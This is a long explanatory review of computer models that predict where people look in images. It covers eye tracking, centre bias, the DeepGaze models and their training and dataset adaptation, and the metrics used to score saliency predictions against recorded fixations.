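# Predicting where people look: AI models of human gaze and their use in saliency detection and hazard anticipation

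## What does it mean to predict where people look?

Gaze prediction means estimating, from an image or video alone, where viewers' eyes will rest. Current models are deep neural networks, programs whose many internal settings are learned from examples, in this case recordings of viewers' eye movements. The usual output is a saliency map, which scores each image location by how strongly it is expected to draw the eye. Psychologists use these maps to test theories of attention, and engineers use them to compress images, judge advertisements and study which parts of the road a driver watches.

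### Why eyes move, and how a camera records it

The human eye sees sharply only in the fovea, a small region at the centre of the retina. The fovea covers about the central 2 degrees of the visual field, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length, and sharpness falls off steadily beyond it. To see something in detail, a person has to point the fovea at it. When someone looks around a scene, the eye moves the fovea from place to place in fast jumps called saccades. Between saccades it pauses in fixations, during which the visual system takes in most of its detail. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* (2014), a review, reports that people typically make about three saccades a second, each lasting 20 to 50 milliseconds, with fixations of 200 to 300 milliseconds between them. The brain largely suppresses vision during saccades.

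People still rely heavily on the rest of the visual field, even though it is blurred. In *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1*, Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues (2024) cite classic experiments in which figure skaters, discus throwers and slalom skiers suffered more from losing peripheral vision than from losing central vision.

Most modern eye trackers are cameras that film the eye under infrared light. *RELAY* (2025) explains that the light leaves a bright reflection on the cornea and that, in the most common arrangement, the pupil appears dark. Software finds the centres of the pupil and the reflection in each frame. When the eye turns, the distance and direction between the two change. That measurement is in camera pixels, so the tracker needs to be calibrated. *Eye tracker calibration* (2024) describes the procedure, in which the person looks at several markers in known positions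 and the software fits an equation that converts eye-image coordinates into screen coordinates. According to *From zero to lab* (2026), modern systems are typically accurate to between half a degree and one degree. That is good enough for most purposes, but an error of one degree can put a fixation on the wrong one of two neighbouring faces.

An eye tracker records a series of gaze positions, which must then be divided into fixations and saccades by some rule. Mairon and Ben-Shahar (2025), in *Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of Its Position on the Display*, recorded 500 positions a second. Their software identified saccades using thresholds of 30 degrees per second for speed and 8,000 degrees per second squared for acceleration, and counted everything else as fixation. An earlier experiment by Bindemann also merged very short fixations with others close to them. The second fixation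 tended to land in different places in the two experiments, and Mairon and Ben-Shahar suspect that the difference in rules is part of the reason.

### From fixations to a fixation density

In the standard experiment, people look at pictures without being given a task, which researchers call free viewing. *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark*, by Kümmerer, Bylinskii and colleagues, describes the best-known test set, which has 300 indoor and outdoor scenes that 39 people each viewed for three seconds. At about three fixations a second, that would give about 350 fixations per picture.

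The dots alone make a poor prediction, because the next viewer will land near them and hardly ever exactly on them. So researchers place a small Gaussian, a bell-shaped mound, on every dot and average the mounds:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathcal{N}(x;\, x_j,\, h^2 I)$$

Here $M$ is the number of fixations, $x_j$ is the location of fixation $j$, $h$ sets the width of each mound, and the identity matrix $I$ makes the mounds round. Each mound has a volume of one, so their average does too. That makes the average a probability distribution over image locations, called the fixation density. If twenty dots fall on one face, their mounds add up to a tall peak, while a single dot in the sky leaves a low bump.

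The choice of $h$ matters, though many researchers set it to one degree of visual angle by convention. Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026) tested this convention in *Raising the Ceiling* by leaving out one viewer at a time and checking how well the density from the others predicted that viewer's fixations. The one-degree density did so badly that they cut it off at the edge of most of their plots. A single width blurs a tight cluster on a small face and gives too much weight to a few stray fixations in empty regions. They instead use narrower mounds where fixations crowd together and wider ones where fixations are sparse, then blend in some general knowledge, including where people tend to look in other pictures. A fixation density is therefore an estimate, and a better method can change it without new eye-movement recordings.

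### Centre bias

Part of that general knowledge is centre bias, the tendency of fixations to fall near the middle of an image whatever it shows. This bias probably has several causes. *Weighting the factors affecting attention guidance during free viewing and visual search* (2022) lists photographers' habit of putting their subject in the middle, and the usefulness of the middle as a starting point for exploring a scene when only a small patch of our vision is sharp.

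Laboratory set-ups make the causes hard to separate because the centre of the picture usually coincides with the centre of the screen, the direction the head is facing and the marker that viewers fixate before the picture appears. Mairon and Ben-Shahar separated some of these by showing 360 photographs to 20 students, with the marker in one of nine places and the picture centred 3.4, 6.8 or 10.2 degrees to the marker's left or right. The first saccade usually headed for the middle of the picture but tended to fall short. By the second fixation, the landing points clustered less than half a degree horizontally from the picture's centre at all three distances. The bias therefore does follow the picture, although the experiment does not rule out an extra pull from the centre of the screen.

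The bias also changes over time. In *Task-dependence in scene perception* (2020), the earliest fixations were equally biased towards the centre under four tasks. The bias then weakened and levelled off after one to two seconds, at a strength that depended on the task.

Centre bias can mislead anyone building a model, because a single blob in the middle, identical for every image, can predict fixations better than an elaborate model that lacks one. Sensible scoring rules therefore credit a model for how much better it predicts fixations than the blob does.

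### What steers the eye

Bottom-up guidance comes from what stands out in the scene, such as one red shape among black ones. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) lists edges, colour contrast, brightness and motion among the properties that attract the eye automatically. Top-down guidance comes from the viewer's task, goals and knowledge. For example, people scan a picture differently when asked to judge the age of someone in it than when asked to guess that person's wealth. The two kinds of guidance can conflict. People told to look at a particular target sometimes look at a more conspicuous object by mistake.

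In everyday activities, where people look depends mostly on their task. Hessels and colleagues describe studies in which people wore eye trackers while making tea. They looked at the handle of a cup just before grasping it and at the tap just before filling the kettle, and most of their fixations fell on things they needed for the task at that moment. When several tasks compete, an influential theory by Hayhoe and Ballard holds that people look wherever it will most reduce their uncertainty, weighted by what is at stake. According to this theory, a driver checks the mirror when they are no longer sure where the car behind is and a mistake could have serious consequences. The task, the viewer's uncertainty and the stakes can't be determined from the pixels alone. In free viewing, people have no assigned task, but their knowledge still affects where they look.

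Overt attention means pointing the eyes at something. People can also attend covertly, to a place they are not looking at. In the usual experiment, Lindsay explains, a person stares at a central point while a cue indicates where in the periphery a faint pattern is likely to appear. People judge the pattern better when it appears in the cued place than elsewhere, even though their eyes have not moved. An eye tracker would record the same fixation in both cases. People can also look straight at something without noticing it. Gaze models learn from eye-tracking recordings, so they predict overt attention.

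### The 1998 model

The program that made saliency a popular subject in computer vision uses bottom-up guidance only. Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, designed it to imitate the early stages of vision in primates. It works like this:

1. The program makes nine versions of the image, each blurrier than the last and half its width and height.
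2. From these it computes brightness, four colour values (red, green, blue and yellow) and the strength of edges at four orientations.
3. It subtracts a coarse version from a fine one, point by point, and ignores the sign. The fine version stands for a small spot and the coarse one for the spot's surroundings, so the difference is large only where the two differ. Six pairings of fine and coarse give 6 maps for brightness, 12 for colour (red against green, blue against yellow) and 24 for orientation, 42 in all.
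4. It rescales every map to the same maximum $M$, finds the average $\bar{m}$ of the map's other peaks, and multiplies the whole map by $(M-\bar{m})^2$. With $M = 10$ and other peaks averaging 2, the factor is 64. With other peaks averaging 9, it is 1. A lone red coat survives this step, and a hedge full of similar leaves nearly vanishes.
5. It adds up the maps of each kind, applies step 4 again to the three sums (brightness, colour, orientation) and averages them into one saliency map.
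6. It moves its focus to the highest point on that map, then suppresses the area for a simulated 500 to 900 milliseconds so that the next-highest point can win. People show a similar reluctance to return to a place they have just looked at, called inhibition of return.

In one test photograph, an orange telephone box stood out strongly in the colour maps, and the program focused on it first. The program also quickly found traffic signs of many shapes and colours, though nobody had designed it to do so.

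However, Itti and colleagues chose the model's settings themselves and took nothing in it from recorded fixations. They had no objective standard for testing it on photographs, so they noted that most of the places it chose were objects of interest such as faces, flags and vehicles. They also acknowledged its main limit, which is that an object can stand out only through a feature that someone has built in. The 1998 version had no motion detector and could not tell a face from any other patch of contrast.

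### Why learned models took over

A neural network learns its features instead. The image passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. Training adjusts the layers' settings until the final output fits the examples. A feature is a pattern that some part of the trained network responds to. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to things like wheels, letters and faces.

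Learning all this from eye movements alone would take far more recordings than exist. A common training set, MIT1003, has only 1,003 images, each viewed by 15 people. Developers therefore pretrain the network on another task with plentiful examples, typically naming the objects in photographs, and then train it, or a small network added on top, to predict fixations.

Kümmerer, Wallis and colleagues measured how much this helps in *Understanding Low- and High-Level Contributions to Fixation Prediction* (2017). On their scale, a model scores 0% if it predicts only as well as the centre bias, and 100% if it predicts each viewer's fixations as well as the other viewers' fixations allow. The 1998 model scored 18.6%. A model that used only local brightness, colour and contrast, but learned from fixations how to combine them, scored 37.2%. Their DeepGaze II, which had the same trainable part but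 used features from a network pretrained on object recognition, scored 80.3%.

The last two models give the cleaner comparison because they differ only in their features, and using object features more than doubled the score. Much of the gain came from faces and text. The contrast-only model still did better on about 10% of the images, so contrast still mattered. DeepGaze II is no longer current. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, 2025) describes recent models as approaching the human standard on existing benchmarks, but reports that performance drops by around 40% when a model trained on one dataset is applied to another.

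Many gaze models have two parts. An encoder condenses the image into a coarse grid of features, where one cell might indicate something face-like but not keep the individual pixels. A decoder then expands the grid into a full-size map. A vision-language model connects an image encoder to a language model, so it can take images and text as input and answer in text. It might answer "the cyclist on the right" when asked where a driver should look, and someone then has to convert that answer into a location to compare it with a fixation.

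### Three things called saliency

*Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (Borji, 2018) distinguishes three different outputs that computer scientists call "saliency". For a photograph of a dog on a beach, a saliency map in the sense used so far would probably peak on the dog's face and stay low on its flank. Researchers test the map by comparing it with where people actually looked.

Salient object detection would instead return a mask that marks every pixel of the dog and leaves everything else blank. Researchers usually score the mask against an outline that a person has drawn, so the tail's pixels count as much as the rest of the dog's, even if no viewer fixated on the tail.

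An attribution map estimates which parts of an input most influenced a network's output, such as the label "dog". It involves no viewer. If the network had learned from its training photographs to associate dogs with beaches, the map might highlight the sand. Saliency maps and attribution maps are easy to confuse because both are often printed as the same red-and-blue overlay on a photograph.

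## How does a deep network predict fixations on an image?

The DeepGaze models, which come mostly from a group at the University of Tübingen, share a basic design. A large pretrained network, called the backbone, computes a long list of features for each part of a photograph. A much smaller network, trained on recorded fixations, reduces each list to a number called a priority. A few simple operations then convert the priorities into a fixation density.

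Given a photograph of a woman at a café table with a chalkboard menu on the wall behind her, a good model would put most of the fixation probability on her face and the writing, and little on the floor. The versions of DeepGaze differ mainly in their backbones and how they use the features.

### The first three versions, 2014 to 2021

eDN, the best model before DeepGaze I, had only three layers of feature detectors because the fixation datasets were too small to train more. *Deep Gaze I* (Kümmerer, Theis and Bethge, 2014) instead used AlexNet, a network already trained on more than a million photographs to name the objects in them. For each location in a picture, AlexNet's last layer of feature detectors gives 256 numbers. DeepGaze I multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training on fixations sets these weights without changing AlexNet.

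DeepGaze I scored 56% on the scale from the centre bias (0%) to other viewers' fixations (100%), compared with 34% for eDN. The feature with the largest weight responded to faces, and the next mainly to text. The third responded to whatever stuck out from its surroundings, such as two people in a desert. DeepGaze I would therefore probably assign high priorities to the woman's face and the menu in the café photograph.

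Kümmerer and colleagues also tried using all of AlexNet's layers. That version predicted new viewers' fixations very well on the pictures it had trained on, but did worse than the simpler version on new pictures. It had overfitted, meaning it had learned peculiarities of its training examples. More viewers would probably not have helped much, because the training set lacked variety in its pictures.

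*DeepGaze II* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2016) switched to a deeper backbone, VGG-19, and replaced the weighted sum with a small four-layer readout network. A weighted sum adds the same amount for a feature whatever else is present, but a readout network can make one feature count only in combination with another. Training this network required more data, so Kümmerer and colleagues started with SALICON, a set of 10,000 images for which people had moved a computer mouse instead of having their eyes tracked.

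DeepGaze II scored 87% on a selection of 463 pictures, but it scored 78% to 80% in later tests by the same group. Of the individual changes, the better backbone improved the predictions most. Adding only the readout network made them slightly worse, probably because of overfitting. The model still missed some text. In a photograph of a bakery, for example, it gave too little probability to a faint logo on the shop window that people looked at.

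Linardos, Kümmerer and colleagues (2021), in *DeepGaze IIE*, found that backbones better at naming objects gave better fixation predictions only up to a point. They improved predictions further by averaging the fixation densities from four different backbones, with three separately trained readout networks for each, and giving all twelve equal weight. The resulting model, DeepGaze IIE, scored 93% on MIT1003.

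Averaging also reduced overconfidence. To measure this, Linardos and colleagues divided each picture into regions that the model expected to receive equal numbers of fixations. In the café photograph, one region might be a small patch around the face and another most of the wall. If the small patch gets fewer fixations than predicted, the model is overconfident. Models with a single backbone were reasonably well calibrated on MIT1003 but strongly overconfident on two datasets they had not trained on. The average of four backbones was almost perfectly calibrated on both.

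Averaging several models with the same backbone did not have this effect. Linardos and colleagues conclude that each backbone has some features that happen to correlate with fixations in MIT1003 but not in other datasets. These features differ between backbones, so the errors partly cancel when models with different backbones are averaged.

### From pixels to priorities in DeepGaze MSDB

Kümmerer and colleagues introduced the next version, DeepGaze MSDB, in their 2025 paper *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*. It starts by making ten copies of the picture at different sizes. Five have a longer side of 128, 256, 512, 768 or 1,024 pixels. The other five are scaled to 5, 10, 17.5, 24 or 30 pixels per degree of visual angle, so their sizes depend on how large the picture looked to the people who viewed it.

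Suppose the café photograph spans 30 degrees of the viewer's visual field. The finest copy in the second group is then 900 pixels wide. If the photograph appears half as large, that copy is only 450 pixels wide, while the 1,024-pixel copy stays the same. The fixed-size copies therefore capture how much of the picture the woman's face fills, and the second group captures how large the face looks to the viewer. Both might affect where people look, and a model with only one input size cannot separate them.

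Each copy goes through two backbones, CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with their captions, is good at representing a scene as a whole. DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels, represents local detail precisely. Together they give 2,560 features at each location. The model rescales the features from all ten copies to an eighth of the original picture's resolution and takes a weighted average.

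A five-layer readout network then reduces the 2,560 features at each location to one priority. It applies the same calculation everywhere, and it can combine the backbones' features but can't learn new spatial patterns. If the face stands out because everyone else in the café has turned away, the backbones have to supply that information. The layers produce 8, 16, 1, 128 and 1 numbers per location. The readout network has 26,460 parameters, most of them in the first layer, where connecting 2,560 features to 8 outputs takes 20,480 weights. The backbones are thousands of times larger. Because the trainable part is so small, it can learn from about 1,000 images.

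### From priorities to probabilities

The priorities are not yet probabilities. They can be negative, and they don't add up to one. DeepGaze MSDB first multiplies the whole map by a number called the priority scaling and blurs it with a Gaussian. It then adds the logarithm of the centre bias, multiplied by a weight, and applies a function called a softmax:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{\,s(x) + w \log c(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{\,s(x') + w \log c(x')}}$$

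Here $s(x)$ is the scaled and blurred priority at location $x$, $c(x)$ is the probability the centre bias gives that location, and $w$ is the weight of the centre bias. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values add up to one. Adding a logarithm inside an exponential is the same as multiplying outside it, so the numerator equals $c(x)^w e^{s(x)}$. The centre bias is therefore a starting estimate that the priorities raise or lower.

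For example, a picture might have only three cells. The left cell, which contains the woman's face, has a priority of 2, and the other two have a priority of 0. The centre bias gives the cells 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and its weight is 1. The exponentials of the priorities are about 7.39, 1 and 1. Multiplying them by the centre bias gives 1.85, 0.50 and 0.25, which add up to 2.60. Dividing each by 2.60 gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.19 and 0.10. The cell with the face is the most probable despite the centre bias, which still makes the middle cell twice as probable as the right one, although the two have the same priority.

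Changing one setting at a time shows what each operation does:

| Setting | Left (face) | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Priority scaling doubled (priorities 4, 0, 0) | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Priority scaling halved (priorities 1, 0, 0) | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Blur spreads the priorities to 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Centre bias weight set to 0 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

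In the real model, the same calculation runs over all the pixels of the picture.

### How training works

Training adjusts the parameters to maximise the log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each place where someone looked. In the example, a fixation on the left cell contributes the natural logarithm of 0.71, or about −0.34, and one on the right cell contributes −2.34. If the model had given the right cell a probability of only 0.001, that fixation would have contributed −6.9, so confident mistakes lower the log-likelihood sharply. The calculation uses the recorded fixations directly, so researchers don't have to turn them into a smooth human map first and choose how much to blur it.

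At each training step, the log-likelihood rises fastest if each cell's priority changes in proportion to its recorded share of fixations minus its predicted share. If five of ten recorded fixations fell on the left cell, three on the middle and two on the right, these differences are −0.21, +0.11 and +0.10. The priority of the left cell, which contains the face, should therefore come down a little, and the other two should go up. Training uses these differences to adjust the readout network's parameters and repeats the process over many pictures.

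As with DeepGaze II, the first round of training uses SALICON's mouse recordings. To save computing time, it uses only one of the ten picture sizes. The second round uses eye-tracking recordings and all ten sizes.

### Why a model does worse on another dataset

Free-viewing experiments differ in their photographs, image sizes, viewing times and equipment. To find out how much these differences matter, Kümmerer and colleagues used five datasets: MIT1003, CAT2000, COCO-Freeview, DAEMONS and FIGRIM. FIGRIM's participants were looking for repeated pictures, so the researchers counted only their first view of each one. They scored each model by its information gain, the number of bits per fixation by which it beats the centre bias.

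| Training | Average information gain on the tested dataset |
|---|---|
| All five datasets, including the tested one | 1.03 |
| One other dataset | more than 40% lower |
| The four other datasets | 0.77 |
| The four other datasets, then adaptation to the tested one | 0.97 |

Training on more varied data still left 58% of the performance gap between datasets. For the last row, Kümmerer and colleagues kept the readout network fixed and adjusted fewer than 20 other parameters to suit the new dataset, which closed 76% of the remaining gap. Five to ten pictures from the new dataset were enough for the adapted model to do better than one using averages of the other datasets' parameters, and about 50 gave nearly the full benefit.

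The effect of adaptation varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Adaptation raised the score only from 1.17 to 1.22 on MIT1003, but from 0.54 to 1.15 on DAEMONS. Most of what the readout network learned seems to have carried over to DAEMONS, but the model's settings were wrong for that dataset.

Without eye-tracking data to adapt it to each dataset, DeepGaze MSDB averaged 0.75 bits across the five datasets, less than the 0.83 of the older DeepGaze IIE. The comparison somewhat favoured DeepGaze IIE, which ran at its best image resolution for each dataset. On another set of 200 greyscale crops from nature photographs, a DeepGaze MSDB trained on all five datasets scored 1.50 bits without adaptation, against 0.66 for DeepGaze IIE. The newer model is clearly better when it can be adapted using local eye-tracking recordings for a few dozen images, but its performance is less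 predictable without them.

The most extreme result was on SALICON, where a version that had skipped the usual training on mouse data scored −0.03, slightly worse than the centre bias alone. Adapting the few dataset parameters raised this to 0.26, close to the 0.31 of a model trained on SALICON itself. People evidently move the mouse to many of the same things they look at, although a model has to weight and spread them differently for the two kinds of data.

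### What the adjustable parameters mean

Ten of the parameters are the weights for the ten picture sizes. The model needed very high-resolution copies of the picture for DAEMONS, while small copies helped for FIGRIM. For all five datasets, it used both copies of fixed size and copies whose size depends on visual angle. Using ten sizes instead of one improved the predictions by only about 0.015 bits, so the extra sizes seem useful mainly because the model can weight them differently for different datasets.

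The priority scaling represents how strongly people prefer the most attractive things in a picture, for example a face over a house. Kümmerer and colleagues expected it to depend on how engaged the viewers were. The model's learned values varied with how long people saw each picture, but viewing time did not explain all the differences.

The width of the blur describes how widely fixations scatter around objects. DAEMONS needed a much narrower blur than the others.

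Two to five parameters describe the shape of the centre bias, and one more sets its weight to prevent double counting. If photographers tend to put faces in the middle, part of the recorded centre bias comes from a preference for faces, which the readout network already predicts. Adding the full centre bias would then give the middle too much probability.

The centre bias and the picture sizes accounted for most of the benefit from adaptation, in about equal shares. Priority scaling added a little. The blur width and the centre bias weight hardly affected the average, but each helped on two of the five datasets.

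Kümmerer and colleagues argue that most of these settings reflect the experiment more than the pictures. They suspect that a model trained on several datasets without these settings learns to recognise which dataset a picture comes from and changes its prediction accordingly, which would not help with pictures from other sources. Their own model probably misses some differences between datasets, because training it on all five together gave no better results on average than training a separate model on each. These differences may include which kinds of object the viewers preferred.

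### Which features the models rely on

The success of object-recognition features suggests that gaze models respond to meaningful things, but a model's score does not show how much those things matter compared with plain contrast. Hayes and Henderson (2021), in *Deep saliency models learn low-, mid-, and high-level features*, examined this in three models of the same generation, DeepGaze II, MSI-Net and SAM-ResNet. They recorded 334,725 fixations from 100 people who looked at 100 scenes for 12 seconds each. The viewers had to memorise half of the scenes and say how much they liked the others.

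Hayes and Henderson took the value that each model had given to every fixated place and used a regression to relate it to several other maps of the same scene. The map of low-level contrast came from the 1998 saliency model. Two mid-level maps showed where outlines ran parallel and where they met. The high-level map came from 408 people who rated how informative or recognisable small circular patches of the scenes were. A final map showed closeness to the centre.

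| Map | MSI-Net | DeepGaze II | SAM-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated meaning | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Low-level contrast | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Parallel outlines | 0.00 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Meeting outlines | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Closeness to centre | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.31 |

The numbers are standardised coefficients, so 0.45 means that DeepGaze II's value rises by 0.45 standard deviations when a place's meaning rating rises by one standard deviation and everything else stays the same. Meaning was the strongest of the scene features for DeepGaze II, narrowly the strongest for MSI-Net, and level with contrast for SAM-ResNet. The mid-level maps hardly mattered, although the models may use mid-level features other than the two in the study.

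The models also combined meaning and contrast differently. Contrast made less difference in places people had rated as meaningful in DeepGaze II, but more difference in the other two models. Models that predict fixations about equally well can therefore do so in different ways.

The regression finds only associations, and the effects of recognisability and contrast are hard to separate because faces and signs tend to be high in both. It also covers only places where people looked, so it doesn't explain why a model gave low values to the rest of the scene. The 2017 comparison of DeepGaze II with its contrast-only counterpart is better evidence that object features improve the predictions.

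The raters also judged each patch on its own, but a scene's meaning depends on how the things in it relate to each other. Wen, Skaza and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps*, tested gaze models on 18 pairs of pictures that look alike but show different events. In a similar pair based on the café photograph, the woman would pour the coffee in one picture and drink it in the other. People looked at different places in the two pictures of a pair, and the median correlation between their fixation maps was only 0.25. For DeepGaze IIE's maps it was 0.95, so its predictions hardly changed. Random variation among the 45 viewers would lower the human figure somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

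Wen and colleagues compared this with a method that is not trained on gaze data. The method removes one object at a time from a picture and measures how much a language model's description of the scene changes. Its maps had a median correlation of about 0.5 within the pairs, closer to the human value. But the objects it ranked highest held people's gaze for about as long as those that DeepGaze IIE ranked highest. The most important object in a scene is often a person or something else that attracts the eye anyway, so a model can do well on that test without representing what is happening.

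DeepGaze MSDB has better backbones than DeepGaze IIE and finds some things that the older model missed, such as a hidden face and a toy animal under someone's foot. Its remaining errors often involve context. In *Raising the Ceiling*, Agrawal and colleagues looked at the six pictures, two of them paintings, where it fell furthest short of the human data. In a river scene, it underestimated how much people would look at road markings in the foreground, which are not usually interesting. It also gave more weight to large, decorative lettering than to an artist's name on a small ticket, which mattered more to viewers. It can also fail on simple patterns. Kümmerer and colleagues show a picture in which it missed a broken circle that attracted people's gaze.

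### Image models since DeepGaze MSDB

In May 2026, Agrawal and colleagues still described DeepGaze MSDB as the state of the art for predicting a fixation density from a photograph. *OpenVAM* (Hooshanfar, Kazerouni and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a model that uses DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The model also covers advertisements and web pages, and it generates a short written explanation of what attracts the eye.

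Hooshanfar and colleagues did not test OpenVAM against DeepGaze MSDB directly, but both groups report results on the Toronto dataset, 120 photographs that neither model had trained on. One measure is how often a model gives a higher value to a fixated place than to another place in the picture. DeepGaze MSDB did so 89.6% of the time without adaptation, and the 7-billion-parameter version of OpenVAM did so 88.3% of the time. The gap is too small to show which model is better, because OpenVAM shrinks every picture to 256 by 256 pixels and the two groups may have scored their models differently. But the results don't suggest that OpenVAM has overtaken DeepGaze MSDB on ordinary photographs.

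The larger recent advance is in predicting the order of fixations. In *DeepGaze3.5-VL*, Agrawal, Bethge and Kümmerer (2026) trained a vision-language model to continue a list of fixations. Each fixation is written as two numbers from 00 to 99, which give its position across and down the picture. The probabilities the model assigns to the digits define a fixation density on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, and this density changes after every fixation. The model reached 2.18 bits per fixation on MIT1003. An earlier DeepGaze model that also uses previous fixations scored 1.49, even after the researchers gave it a more capable image encoder than the new model's. DeepGaze MSDB's score of 1.24 on the same dataset is not comparable, because that model predicts all of a viewer's fixations at once, without using any of them as input.

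Experiments with this model also suggest that any single saliency map is limited in how well it can predict later fixations. Agrawal, Bethge and Kümmerer trained a version that could not learn from the order of fixations. It predicted the earliest fixations well, with an information gain of about 2.7 bits, but the gain fell to about 0.25 bits by the twelfth. The full model predicted early and late fixations about equally well. Once people have looked at the obvious things in a picture, where they look next depends much more on where they have already looked.

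## How is a prediction scored, and how near are models to the human ceiling?

Researchers use about half a dozen standard scores, or metrics, to compare a prediction with recorded fixations. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) sorts them into two groups. Location-based metrics use the model's values at the exact points where people fixated. Distribution-based metrics blur the fixations into a smooth map and compare it with the model's map.

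### Scores at the fixated places

Information gain, the bits per fixation by which a model beats a baseline, has this formula:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{p(x_i)}{p_b(x_i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of fixations, $p(x_i)$ is the model's probability for the location of fixation $i$, and $p_b(x_i)$ is the baseline's probability for the same location. The baseline is usually the centre bias.

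Suppose a model gave three fixated places probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and the baseline gave them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The ratios are 2, 4 and 1, whose base-2 logarithms are 1, 2 and 0 bits, so the mean gain is 1 bit. This means the model gave the fixated places twice the baseline's probability, on a geometric average. If it had given the third place only 0.01, that fixation would have scored −3.3 bits, cancelling the gains from the other two and lowering the mean to −0.1 bits.

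AUC, short for "area under the curve", is how often a map gives a higher value to a place where somebody looked (a fixation) than to another place in the same picture. With ties counted as half, chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The name comes from an equivalent calculation, which lowers a threshold through the map's values, plots the share of fixations above it against the share of other pixels above it, and measures the area under the resulting curve.

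AUC depends only on the order of the values. In the three-cell example from the previous section, doubling the priority scaling changed the probabilities from 0.71, 0.19 and 0.10 to 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. The order stays the same, so the AUC does too, although the information gain could fall a lot. An overconfident model can therefore have an excellent AUC.

AUC also rewards centre bias. Shuffled AUC removes that reward by taking the comparison places from people's fixations on other pictures, because those fixations cluster in the middle too. The two measures rank models differently on CAT2000, whose 2,000 test pictures range from indoor scenes to cartoons and fractals. On the CAT2000 leaderboard of the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark, a map of the centre bias alone scores 0.84 on AUC, and SalGAN, a deep network from 2017, scores 0.81. On shuffled AUC, SalGAN scores 0.64 and the centre-bias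 map 0.12. The centre-bias map probably falls so far below chance because the map for each picture is built from the fixations on all the others, which are also used as the comparison places.

Normalized Scanpath Saliency (NSS) rescales the model's map $m$ to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then averages its values at the fixations:

$$\mathrm{NSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{m(x_i)-\bar m}{\sigma_m}$$

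An NSS of 2 means that the fixated places lie, on average, two standard deviations above the mean of the map.

### Scores that compare two maps

Papers on drivers' gaze most often report the correlation coefficient (CC) and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $g$ for the human map and $m$ for the model's map, they are:

$$\mathrm{CC} = \frac{\sum_x (m(x)-\bar m)(g(x)-\bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_x (m(x)-\bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x (g(x)-\bar g)^2}} \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_x g(x)\log\frac{g(x)}{m(x)}$$

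Correlation is 1 when the two maps rise and fall together perfectly. KL divergence requires both maps to sum to 1. It is 0 when they are identical and grows the more they differ, so lower is better. Histogram similarity (SIM) adds up the smaller of the two values at each location, $\sum_x \min(m(x), g(x))$. It is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap.

These three can disagree even on a tiny example. Divide the café photograph into the woman's face, the menu and everything else, and compare two invented models:

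| | Face | Menu | Everything else | CC | SIM | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | | |
| Model A | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

Correlation doesn't distinguish the two models. A scores better on similarity because it overlaps more with the viewers' map. B scores much better on KL divergence because A gave almost no probability to places that received a tenth of the fixations. The models would tie on AUC, since both rank the three areas correctly. A is a reasonable choice for predicting where people are most likely to look, but B is the better choice when the model must not rule out places where people do look.

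Distribution-based scores also depend on how researchers make the human map. In July 2023, Kümmerer and colleagues, who run the MIT/Tübingen benchmark, found that they had blurred CAT2000's human maps by the wrong amount. Correcting the blur changed every model's CC, KL and SIM scores, although the models and fixations were the same.

### One density, a separate map for each metric

For years, researchers scored a single map from each model on every metric. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2018), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, argue that this causes much of the disagreement between the metrics' rankings of models. They treat each model as a probability density over fixations and, for each metric, derive the map with the best expected score. This requires no retraining or extra eye-tracking data.

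| Metric | Map with the best expected score |
|---|---|
| Information gain, NSS | The density itself |
| AUC | The density, or any rescaling that keeps the order |
| Shuffled AUC | The density divided by the centre bias |
| KL divergence, CC | The density, blurred as much as the human map (for CC, a close approximation) |
| SIM | No formula, so a numerical search finds it |

The blurring in the fourth row is needed because KL and CC compare a model's map with a human map that researchers make by blurring fixations. Even a model that predicted the true density exactly would have to blur its prediction to match.

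Kümmerer and colleagues showed that no single map can score best on every metric. They invented a fixation density, drew 1,000 sets of 100 fixations from it, and scored five maps derived from it. Each map scored best only on the metrics it was designed for. For example, the map designed for AUC had an NSS of 1.37, compared with 2.02 for the blurred map.

The same thing happened with real models on MIT1003. When Kümmerer and colleagues scored the unblurred densities on every metric, DeepGaze II scored higher than SalGAN on NSS (2.49 to 2.22) but lower on correlation (0.733 to 0.749). With the blurred maps, DeepGaze II scored higher on correlation too (0.807 to 0.765). When they gave each metric its own map, DeepGaze II ranked first of six models on all seven metrics.

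This doesn't guarantee agreement for every model, because the derived map is the best one only if the density is right. AIM, an older model whose density was too sharp, scored slightly higher on NSS with the blurred map than with the map derived for NSS. Two good densities can also make different kinds of mistakes, as models A and B do.

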